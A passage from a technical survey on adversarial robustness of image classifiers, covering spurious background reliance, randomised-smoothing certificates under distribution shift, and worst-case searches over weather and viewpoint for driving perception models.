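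Noise tests gave a similar result. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mainly on the object. With stronger ℓ2 training, this difference shrank on two datasets. With ℓ∞ training, it shrank on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this is because a smaller change is enough to make a background suit a wrong class when there are 1,000 classes. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), an earlier paper by Moayeri, Feizi and two others, had reported the shift away from the object but not explained it.

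### Other evidence on backgrounds

A separate group found the same weakness by accident. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) introduced a tool that let researchers alter a 3D scene and watch a network's answer change. Two of the five researchers who tried it noticed that an adversarially trained network was unusually sensitive to the background. The paper then tested a different pair of networks on real objects with misleading natural backgrounds. The ordinary ResNet-50 was right 22.3% of the time and the ℓ2 adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing.

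*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to replace the background while leaving the object unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50 on 1,000 images.

| Background | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training (ε = 4/255) | ℓ2 training (ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 83.2% | 80.9% |
| Generated to suit the object's class | 96.7% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
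| Coloured | 88.2% | 53.2% | 44.4% |
| Textured | 85.5% | 54.6% | 48.0% |

The ordinary network starts with an advantage, because Malik and colleagues selected images that a group of ordinary networks, including a ResNet-50, had classified correctly. It is fairer to compare the share of its accuracy that each network kept. On coloured backgrounds, the ordinary network kept 90%, the network with ℓ∞ training kept 64% and the one with ℓ2 training kept 55%. On backgrounds that suited the class, all three kept at least 98%.

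The three networks rank as the dual-norm argument predicts, but a red or green background doesn't point to a wrong class the way water behind a land bird does. The corruption tests showed that adversarially trained networks also do badly in fog and at low contrast, so a general sensitivity to broad patterns of colour and light could explain much of this loss.

### ObjectNet and the correction for accuracy

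Moayeri and colleagues also looked for the effect in unedited photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects against unusual backgrounds, which breaks the correlations in ImageNet. The corruptions in ImageNet-C distort both object and background and leave those correlations in place. If spurious features are the problem, adversarial training should do extra harm on ObjectNet but not on ImageNet-C.

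Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on ImageNet across the networks. On ObjectNet the fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks, so their accuracy there fell proportionally more than their ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet-C average covered noise, blur and digital effects but not simulated weather, so it excludes the large losses in fog.

Dividing by ImageNet accuracy corrects less well than effective robustness does, because the resulting fraction also varies among ordinary networks. In Liu and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ObjectNet, but most of the drop was what one would expect from a less accurate network.

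Backgrounds may not explain all of the remainder either. ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, and *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* found that turning an object changed the adversarially trained network's output more than the ordinary network's for three of four 3D models. So although the ObjectNet result is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, the ImageNet-9 experiment is better evidence for it.

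### Robust features and core features

Other researchers see adversarial training as a way to make networks use the features that people use. The best-known argument comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels y of +1 and −1:

- f is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label;
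- f is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that the correlation survives the worst allowed change.

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks learn many such features because these features help with classification, and that attacks exploit them.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered CIFAR-10 training images very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified each as a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, nearly every new label was wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must have contained information that also predicts the class of ordinary images.

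On this account, adversarial training keeps a network from relying on patterns that people can't see, and the features that remain look more meaningful. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, note earlier findings that adversarial training seems to shift networks from relying on texture towards relying on shape, which people also use to recognise objects.

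A robust feature can still be spurious, because the definition of a robust feature does not depend on whether it determines the label. A change of eight brightness levels cannot turn a lake into a meadow, so the lake behind a duck is a robust but spurious feature. The fine texture of the duck's feathers is a core feature, but a small attack can alter it. Adversarial training could therefore make a network rely less on the feathers and more on both the duck's outline and the lake. This would explain why adversarially trained networks do better on drawings, where outlines survive, but worse on images with mismatched backgrounds.

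Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, which is a preference, set in advance, for some features over others. In their mathematical model, training against an ℓ2 attack makes the classifier rely less on features that respond strongly to input changes with a small ℓ2 norm. That preference is based on the size of pixel changes and has no connection to what causes the label.

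Later work disputes how much non-robust features explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features are of little use when a network learns without labels, and they regard them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, discarding them would be less of a loss. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that many weak attacks exploit blind spots of a single network rather than features of the data. They also trained a network in the ordinary way on images meant to contain only robust features. This network was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, and their analysis showed that the images still contained non-robust features.

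### Spurious features that improve the adversarial score

Moayeri and colleagues also found that a spurious feature can raise measured adversarial robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Five classes were usually red and the other five usually green. Ordinary networks trained on these images were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked images.

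A tint of 0.25 is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker cannot remove it. Any large and reliable background should be equally safe from attack. If the engineer measures the pedestrian detector's adversarial robustness on photographs from the city where it was trained, part of a good score may come from the detector's reliance on crossings and pavements. That part would disappear in a city where people walk in other places.

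### Weaker core features with little data

Adversarial training can also reduce the use of a core feature when there is no spurious feature to replace it. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks aimed at the object itself, such as darkening a bird but not its surroundings. In their linear model, only one direction carries the true signal, and there are fewer training examples than dimensions. The weight on the signal relates to the weight on everything else as

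(r − 2ε) : 2γ,

where r is the distance between the two classes along the signal, ε is the training budget, and γ depends only on the other directions. With r = 12, training with a budget of 4.5 reduces the first number from 12 to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The classifier then relies more on accidental differences between the few examples it has.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with a ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds. Training against lighting attacks on the bird increased the error under those attacks when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and reduced it when there were more. A team with few pictures of a rare kind of road user could therefore make its detector worse at recognising them by training against attacks of this type.

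### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce spurious reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which the effect is reversed. They model one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and one spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature also has a separability, which measures how far apart its values for the two classes are relative to the random variation within a class.

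Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes as the model learns. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure. They train a linear classifier on clean data, shift every example by ε in the direction that hurts this classifier most, and train a second classifier on the shifted data. They then test both classifiers on balanced data, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

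Small ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier more accurate than the first under moderate bias, when the spurious feature agreed with the label often but far from always. This held for a wide range of separabilities. Under strong bias, the improvement remained only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one; if the spurious feature was more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy. The ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any regime.

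An ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every feature by the same amount towards the wrong class, so it removes the largest share of signal from the feature with the weakest average signal. As a rough illustration, suppose that each feature averages 1 when it points to the right class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The core feature is always right, so its average signal is 1. A spurious feature that is right 60% of the time has an average signal of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A shift of 0.01 removes 1% of the core signal and 5% of the spurious one, which favours the core feature. But if the spurious feature has values of ±2 and is right 95% of the time, its average signal is 1.8. The same shift then removes about 0.6% of the spurious signal, which favours the spurious feature.

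These conditions fit the earlier finding that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on a spurious feature only when that feature has the larger scale. They may also help explain why the ℓ∞ networks gave mixed results on ImageNet-9. Some of the ℓ∞-trained Wide ResNet-50 networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested as an extension had smaller background gaps than the ordinary version. Their theory doesn't explain this reduction, although lower overall accuracy may account for part of it.

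Wang and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from linear classifiers and synthetic data. In their main calculations, the perturbations (ε = 0.01) are very small compared with the features, whose class averages lie between 0.5 and 3 from the midpoint. Standard adversarial training, which computes a new attack at every step, gave matching results on the same kind of synthetic data. They did not test images, for which they consider separability hard to measure or adjust.

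The engineer therefore can't work out in advance whether ℓ∞ training would make the pedestrian detector depend more or less on crossings. ℓ2 training is more likely to increase that dependence than reduce it. The engineer could measure the effect directly with a version of the ImageNet-9 test, by pasting the same pedestrians onto crossings and onto open stretches of road and comparing how many more of them each detector misses on the open road.

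## What a robustness guarantee covers when the inputs change

Most of the adversarial scores so far come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certified radius removes this doubt because it comes with a proof. But the proof covers one image at a time, and a robustness figure for a whole model also depends on which images the engineer tested. The proof therefore doesn't assure the engineer that the pedestrian detector will be stable in general, such as in fog or in another city.

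### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the standard form of a method that can certify large networks. The method certifies a new classifier g built from the original network f, rather than f itself. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

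Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65 = 0.58. This is slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

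With only two classes, the proof takes four steps:

1. An attacker changes x by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. The answer of g stays the same as long as f still gives class A to more than half of them.
2. All we know about f is that it gives class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses most of class A when the copies move by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
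3. For this worst classifier, the share of copies still in class A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. That share is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

In the example, a change of length 0.5 could at worst reduce the share from 99% to 63%, and g would still answer A.

This is the same distance as in the half-space model of Ford and colleagues, which depended on a nearly flat boundary. In the proof, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee for g holds whatever shape the boundary of f has. The network f itself may still have errors very close to x.

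Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to one minus this bound and abstain if the bound is not above one half. Certifying one image on a graphics card of the time took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

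### Constant answers and correct answers

The procedure never uses the image's correct label. An engineer who certifies a photograph could confuse three different statements:

- The model gives the same answer for every image within R of this photograph.
- That answer is correct.
- The model's answers will also be constant and correct on images of another kind, such as foggy ones.

The theorem proves only that the model's answer stays the same for inputs near this photograph. A wrong answer, such as "no pedestrian" for a photograph that shows a pedestrian, can also have a certified radius of 0.58.

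*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) considers an extreme case, a classifier that always predicts the same class. Its prediction never changes, so only the number of noisy copies limits the radius that the procedure can certify. The average certified radius (ACR), a common summary score, counts every wrong prediction as a radius of zero. Even so, the paper proves that the constant classifier's ACR can be made arbitrarily large. In an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier scored 0.565, while one that correctly classified about 90% of the noisy copies of every image scored 0.544.

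The engineer has to check on labelled images whether the answers are correct. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which g is correct and has a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with a model that was 67% accurate without an attack. At radius 3, the best model had a certified accuracy of 12% and was 44% accurate without an attack. These figures come from a sample of 500 test images and are evidence about similar images.

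A certificate with a radius of 0.58 for a clear photograph does not cover a foggy version of it, because even the mildest fog in CIFAR-10-C changes an image by nearly five times that radius on average.

The engineer can also run the procedure directly on a foggy photograph. The resulting certificate is just as valid, because the theorem assumes nothing about where x came from. However, results in clear weather don't determine how large the radius will be in fog, or how often the certified answer will be right.

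### Certified radii on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, certified smoothed CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C. They used models from three training methods, all of which add Gaussian noise to the training images, and sorted the 15 corruptions by frequency. The high-frequency group contained noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and the low-frequency group contained fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast.

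The ACR fell by up to 54% between clean images and the highest severity on the low-frequency group, but fell much less on noise. The frequency account predicts this pattern for networks trained on noise. The table gives the ACR for three versions of the training, all with σ = 0.25.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Frost | Fog | Contrast | Mean of all 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
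| Gaussian noise only | 0.461 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.187 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| Noise and a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.185 | 0.439 |
| FourierMix and its own consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.432 | 0.275 | 0.220 | 0.460 |

Sun, Mehra and colleagues proposed FourierMix as a remedy. It splits a training image into its frequencies, randomly strengthens or weakens each one and shifts its phase (the position of its waves), and reassembles the image. It then blends the result with rotated, shifted or similarly transformed copies. Because the changes are proportional to each frequency's original strength, low frequencies get as much variation as high ones. An accompanying penalty trains the network to give similar outputs for noisy copies of one image and for its different FourierMix versions.

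Together, these changes raised the mean ACR on corrupted images by 26.7%. A simpler consistency penalty on noisy copies had already raised the mean from 0.363 to 0.439, so most of this gain did not require FourierMix. But the two methods have the same ACR on clean images, so the further increase in ACR on foggy images, from 0.235 to 0.275, suggests that the wider range of frequencies also helped. The ACR on foggy images was still only about half its value on clean images.

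The gap was larger on ImageNet, where noise training alone gave a mean ACR on corrupted images 57% below the clean value. FourierMix with its penalty raised the mean from 0.256 to 0.397, but the simpler penalty reached 0.395 without FourierMix.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the fall to a weakness of the certified models, because other networks remain accurate on the same corrupted images. But those networks classify the images without extra noise. Fog and reduced contrast shrink the differences between pixels while σ stays the same, so the added noise hides more of the picture. Reducing the contrast of two images also moves them closer together, so even a perfect classifier might need smaller radii to tell them apart. Some of the fall may therefore be unavoidable, but it still matters for security because an attacker would need a smaller change to alter the answer.

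A lower ACR in fog also doesn't show whether the fog caused more wrong answers or only reduced the radii of correct ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues show that the ACR gives great weight to easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. They found that training methods with a higher ACR than plain noise training did worse than it on hard images. An engineer would learn more from certified accuracy at a stated radius, measured separately in clear weather and in fog.

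Other certification methods calculate bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs within ε, without using noise. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared ways to train networks for this kind of certification and concluded that such training could improve performance on shifted data. At the usual CIFAR-10 ε of 8/255, however, the method with the highest certified accuracy, 35.4%, was only 54.3% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training.

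### Attacks on images from another distribution

Evidence from attacks covers many more models. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 adversarially trained models under 23 shifts: the 15 standard corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The attacks targeted the shifted images themselves, so a foggy image counted as a success only if the model classified it correctly and no attack within the budget changed the prediction.

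Robustness to attack was lower on shifted images than on ordinary test images, by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 budget and 27 for ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ budget. For the CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, the loss was 30 points in fog, 32 at reduced contrast and 38 on drawings and other renditions.

Part of each loss comes from ordinary mistakes on the shifted images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.2% accurate on the original test set and 76.0% under shift. Its accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. The attacks left about 76% of its correct answers intact on the original images but only 58% on the shifted ones, so the shift also made the remaining correct answers easier to attack.

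For most shifts, a straight line predicted robustness on shifted images from robustness on the original ones with r² above 0.9. The relation was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, CIFAR-10 renditions and ImageNet-A. How much of an improvement carries over depends on the slope of the line, not on how closely it fits. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on ordinary images went with a gain of only about one point in fog. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original test set and predicted average robustness under shift of only 66%, 71% and 43% in the three settings. This assumes that the lines stay straight far beyond the models tested, and a new training method could depart from them.

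These lines relate one adversarial score to another. When Li and colleagues instead tried to predict ordinary accuracy on shifted images from adversarial robustness on the original ones, they found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. For example, CARD-Deck, then the leading model on a public ranking for corruptions, was 83.5% accurate on shifted images without an attack, better than the most adversarially robust model. Under attack, it was 1.0% accurate on original images and 0.5% on shifted ones.

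Robustness to one kind of attack may not extend to other kinds either. Robustness at one ℓp budget predicted robustness at larger budgets and under other norms fairly well, with r² above 0.7. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, however, it was almost unrelated to robustness against an attack that slightly bends the image, or against one that limits changes by a learned measure of visual similarity. It did correlate well with robustness against an attack that changes colours.

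A model's robustness rank can change when the data or the attack changes. One CIFAR-10 model ranked 70th for robustness on the original test set but third on a combined score for shifted data and unfamiliar attacks, mainly because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks well. Another fell from 22nd to 57th. It lost 46 points of robustness on images with Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9.

### New domains and an unseen hospital

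Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached a more favourable conclusion about both certificates and attack tests. They trained models on images from several sources and tested them on a source left out of training. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the average certified radius (ACR) of a smoothed ResNet-50 fell by only about 6% on the unseen style.

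This differs greatly from the 54% fall under severe low-frequency corruptions. One likely reason is that the PACS models trained on three different styles, while the CIFAR-10 models trained on one dataset. Another may be that a change of style does not reduce contrast as consistently as fog does.

Visual similarity between styles did not explain how well robustness carried over to an unseen style. Photographs differed most from the other styles by a standard measure of distance between image collections, but when photographs were the unseen style, the average certified radius (ACR) for small shifts in position was higher on them than on the styles used for training.

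Results from attacks also varied greatly between datasets. The table shows results for adversarially trained models under a strong combination of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras in different locations, and CAMELYON17 contains images from different hospitals of tissue that may be cancerous.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, unseen source | Under attack, familiar sources | Under attack, unseen source |
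|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

In these results, some robustness survives, and models with more robustness on familiar sources usually keep more on unseen ones, as Alhamoud and colleagues emphasise. But robustness of 4.0% at a new camera location would be little use to anyone relying on the original 52.9%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy at the new location when there was no attack, from 44.1% for an ordinary model to 27.5%.

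At the unseen hospital, the model's ordinary accuracy in recognising tumours fell by only 4 points, while its accuracy under attack fell by 22. Certified accuracy against pixel changes also fell there, by four times as much as on PACS. A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the loss of protection.

### Faster certificates and their calibration data

A smoothing certificate remains valid wherever the image comes from. Some recent methods give up this property to save time, since a car can't run a network thousands of times on every frame.

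*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the probabilities that smoothing would otherwise estimate from noisy copies of the input. It compares these predictions with full smoothing on a set of calibration images to calculate a safety margin, which it subtracts from every later prediction of p_A. One run of the second network then replaces up to 10,000 runs of the original. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of full smoothing on four image datasets.

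The margin is reliable only if later images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. If fog makes the second network overconfident, the method can report a radius that is too large. Even without a shift, the main experiments allowed the bound on p_A to fail for up to 25% of images, though Park and colleagues also tested stricter settings.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a simpler test, which an image passes if the network is confident enough about one noisy copy of it. They set the confidence threshold with a few hundred unlabelled images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this reduced certification from 1,950 network runs to one, plus 50 to obtain the answer itself. With this test, 56.1% of images passed, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing.

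Under this guarantee, in expectation, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed the model's answer. Because this is an average over inputs, the rate can be higher for a particular class or a rare kind of image. The guarantee also requires that the images, before any attack, follow the same distribution as the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent images after a shift, which needs no labels but requires running full smoothing on those images. They leave a method that handles the shift itself to future work.

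If the pedestrian detector used full smoothing, each certificate would therefore remain valid in fog, but more answers might be wrong and the radii might shrink. If it used a fast method calibrated in clear weather, the certificates might be wrong more often than the guarantee allows.

### The data behind a security claim

Even an engineer who claims robustness only against attackers must therefore name the data used to establish the claim, the norm, ε and the confidence level. For full smoothing, the engineer could report the share of labelled, clear-weather photographs from one city on which the detector was correct and no ℓ2 change below 0.5 could alter its answer. For a faster certificate, the engineer would also have to describe the calibration images and say when they will be replaced.

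An attacker may be able to choose the time and place of an attack. If the attacker can wait for fog, robustness measured on clear photographs may greatly overstate the detector's protection. The engineer would need to repeat the certification or attack tests on labelled photographs from foggy roads.

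## Searching for the worst case among natural conditions

An attacker who waits for fog uses a condition that would have occurred anyway, so an engineer can look for bad conditions without assuming an attacker. The engineer searches over fog density, rain, the height of the sun or the camera's viewpoint for the setting at which the pedestrian detector does worst, which is called the natural worst case. Like adversarial testing, this search looks for the largest error, but it uses changes that a camera could record on the road instead of small pixel changes.

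### The worst fog for one photograph

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, gave this idea a general form. A function G(x, δ) takes a photograph x and a setting δ, such as a fog density, and returns the same scene under that setting. If Δ is the range of settings to consider, y the correct label and L the loss, the natural worst case is the δ that reaches

max over δ in Δ of L(G(x, δ), y).

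An ordinary norm-bounded attack is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attacker chooses thousands of numbers but must keep the image close to the original photograph. Searching over fog involves varying only one number, which can change the image much more.

For fog, G can be Koschmieder's law, I = J·t + A·(1 − t) with t = e^(−βd), and δ is the density β. Suppose that a pedestrian in a light coat (brightness 160 out of 255) stands 40 metres from the car, in front of dark trees (brightness 60) that are 140 metres away. The fog itself has a brightness of 220. The difference in brightness between coat and trees is then

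160·e^(−140β) − 60·e^(−40β).

Suppose also that the detector's loss rises as this difference approaches zero. Visibility in the table is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, about 3/β.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Coat | Trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 160 | 60 | +100 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 171 | 141 | +30 |
| 0.0098 | 305 m | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 193 | 210 | −17 |
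| 0.03 | 100 m | 202 | 218 | −16 |

Fog brightens the distant trees faster than it brightens the coat. At a visibility of about 305 metres the two are equally bright, and in denser fog the coat stands out again as a darker shape. If Δ runs from clear air to β = 0.03, the worst case is therefore a fairly light fog in the middle of the range. An engineer who tested only at visibilities of 600, 150 and 100 metres would miss it.

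A gradient search can also miss the worst case. If the search starts at β = 0.02, thinning the fog reduces the difference and leads to the true worst case, but if it starts at β = 0.03, thickening the fog reduces the difference, so the search gets stuck at the limit of the range. With one factor, the engineer can try every density in small steps. With five factors and 40 settings for each, there are about 100 million combinations per photograph, so some form of optimisation is necessary.

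The engineer must also decide whether to search separately for each photograph. The worst density for this pedestrian may be harmless for one in a dark coat. Choosing the worst density for each photograph separately gives a lower score than choosing the single density with the worst average. The single density is more useful for deciding which weather should keep the car off the road, while the separate search finds more of the scenes the detector can't handle.

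### Training against generated conditions

Robey and colleagues used the same maximum for training, replacing x + δ with G(x, δ) in the adversarial training objective.

For some changes, G is easy to write down. A rotation needs only an angle, and a few lines of code can repaint the black background of a handwritten digit in any colour. No simple formula can add snow to a photograph of a street, so for changes like this the researchers learned G from data. They used MUNIT, an existing network for translating one kind of image into another, and trained it on one collection of images without snow and another with snow. The images needed no labels, and the two collections did not have to show the same scenes. MUNIT learns to separate what an image shows from the conditions in which it was taken. In these experiments, eight numbers between 0 and 1 described the conditions, and changing them could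 turn a dusting of snow into a blizzard.

The paper compares three ways to use G during training:

- Model-based data augmentation adds images with randomly chosen settings.
- Model-based robust training draws k sets of random settings and keeps the set with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ for k steps, as PGD does with pixels.

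On some ImageNet-C corruptions, these methods were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the baselines, which included norm-bounded adversarial training. A generator trained on one dataset also helped on others, and two generators could be combined to handle two simultaneous changes. These gains apply only to conditions that somebody anticipated, because G can learn snow only from snowy images. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also worked towards certificates for real-world shifts. Such a certificate could cover only the images the generator can produce.

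### Adversarial viewpoints

Viewpoint is another factor that the engineer can search. ObjectNet includes unusual viewpoints but assigns them at random, so it measures average performance over viewpoints rather than the worst case. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that earlier researchers searched for bad viewpoints with a renderer that supplies gradients, but that this method requires a 3D model of each object.

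ViewFool, the method behind the ImageNet-V test set, starts from photographs instead. According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), it builds a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from several photographs and can render the object from other directions. It then searches for a distribution of viewpoints that gives a high loss. An entropy term favors spread-out distributions, because a failure at one exact angle might disappear when the camera moves slightly.

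The ordinary ConvNeXt-B that Liu and colleagues tested got only about a fifth of the ImageNet-V images right. But ImageNet-V is a fixed set, and another search aimed at ConvNeXt-B could find viewpoints that are worse for it.

### Three driving tests from 2026

When a car drives badly in a rainy city, either the rain or the road layout may be responsible. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two by redrawing 2,304 recorded driving scenes with Flux, an image generator, while keeping the roads and vehicles in place. The ten styles included heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and motion blur. The researchers then tested three planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car, and gave each a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

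Each planner had an ordinary version, one trained on five of the styles, and one built on DINOv3, a large pre-trained image network with frozen weights. All versions were tested on the other five styles, which none had been trained on.

| Planner | Ordinary, original images | Ordinary, altered images | Trained on other styles, altered images | Frozen DINOv3, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
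| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 87.2 |

On the original images, the versions of each planner scored within 1.2 points of one another, so standard performance doesn't explain the differences. Freezing the weights was important. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller DINOv3 network for driving, it scored 79.9 on altered images, compared with 84.5 when frozen, although both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. CLIP similarly lost much of its advantage on ImageNetV2 when researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

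These scores are averages over styles and may be far from the worst case. If a planner fails in 10% of scenes under each of five styles, the share of scenes with at least one failure could be from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the failures overlap across styles. Picking the worst style for each scene would give the actual share.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied changes that affect only part of the scene. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, uses the driving simulator CARLA to add 14 kinds of misleading but natural detail, each at five severity levels. Examples include tyre marks, repaired cracks, reflections, and railings whose shadows look like lane markings. Seven lane detectors lost an average of 5.3 points of accuracy overall, 2.5 at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe. Since losses grew with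 severity, weighting the five levels equally would have given an average of at least 5.8, so the 5.3 average must give more weight to the milder levels.

Which condition is worst depends on the measure and the model. Shadows lowered the lane detectors' accuracy more than reflections did (7.2 points against 6.9). Reflections did more harm to their F1 score, which also penalises detecting lanes that aren't there (13.4 against 12.8). For four vision-language driving models, shadows did the least harm, and traffic blocking the view of the road did the most.

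Zhang and colleagues also found that PGD adversarial training improved lane detection by less than 1.5 points under these illusions. Their own method, which copies confusing regions from difficult images into other training images, improved it by 4.2 points. Training on small pixel attacks was thus a poor substitute for training on the relevant kind of difficulty. The illusions also affected two small robot vehicles on a model road. One completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them.

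*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) measures how severe a condition must become before a detector first fails. This resembles the search for the smallest successful attack, but size is measured by severity instead of a norm. Pettersen and Zhu raised the severity of seven simulated conditions from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% on 100 images, and recorded the first level at which the detector's output changed. The table shows the average level for four of the conditions.

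| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Brighter image | 100% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darker image | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% fog as a practical limit for Faster R-CNN, but 70% is the average fog level at which the model failed, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If the failure levels follow a bell curve, the model fails on about one image in six before the fog reaches 52%. An operating limit would have to be much lower than 70%, as their remarks on the variation between images suggest.

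The definition of failure also misses some important cases, because it compares the detector's output only with its own output on the clear image, and only for the object it recognises best. It doesn't count a failure when the detector misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog, or when it loses the pedestrian in fog but still finds a large car nearby. To catch these cases, the engineer would need to use correct labels and score every pedestrian.

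### When the generator or the range is wrong

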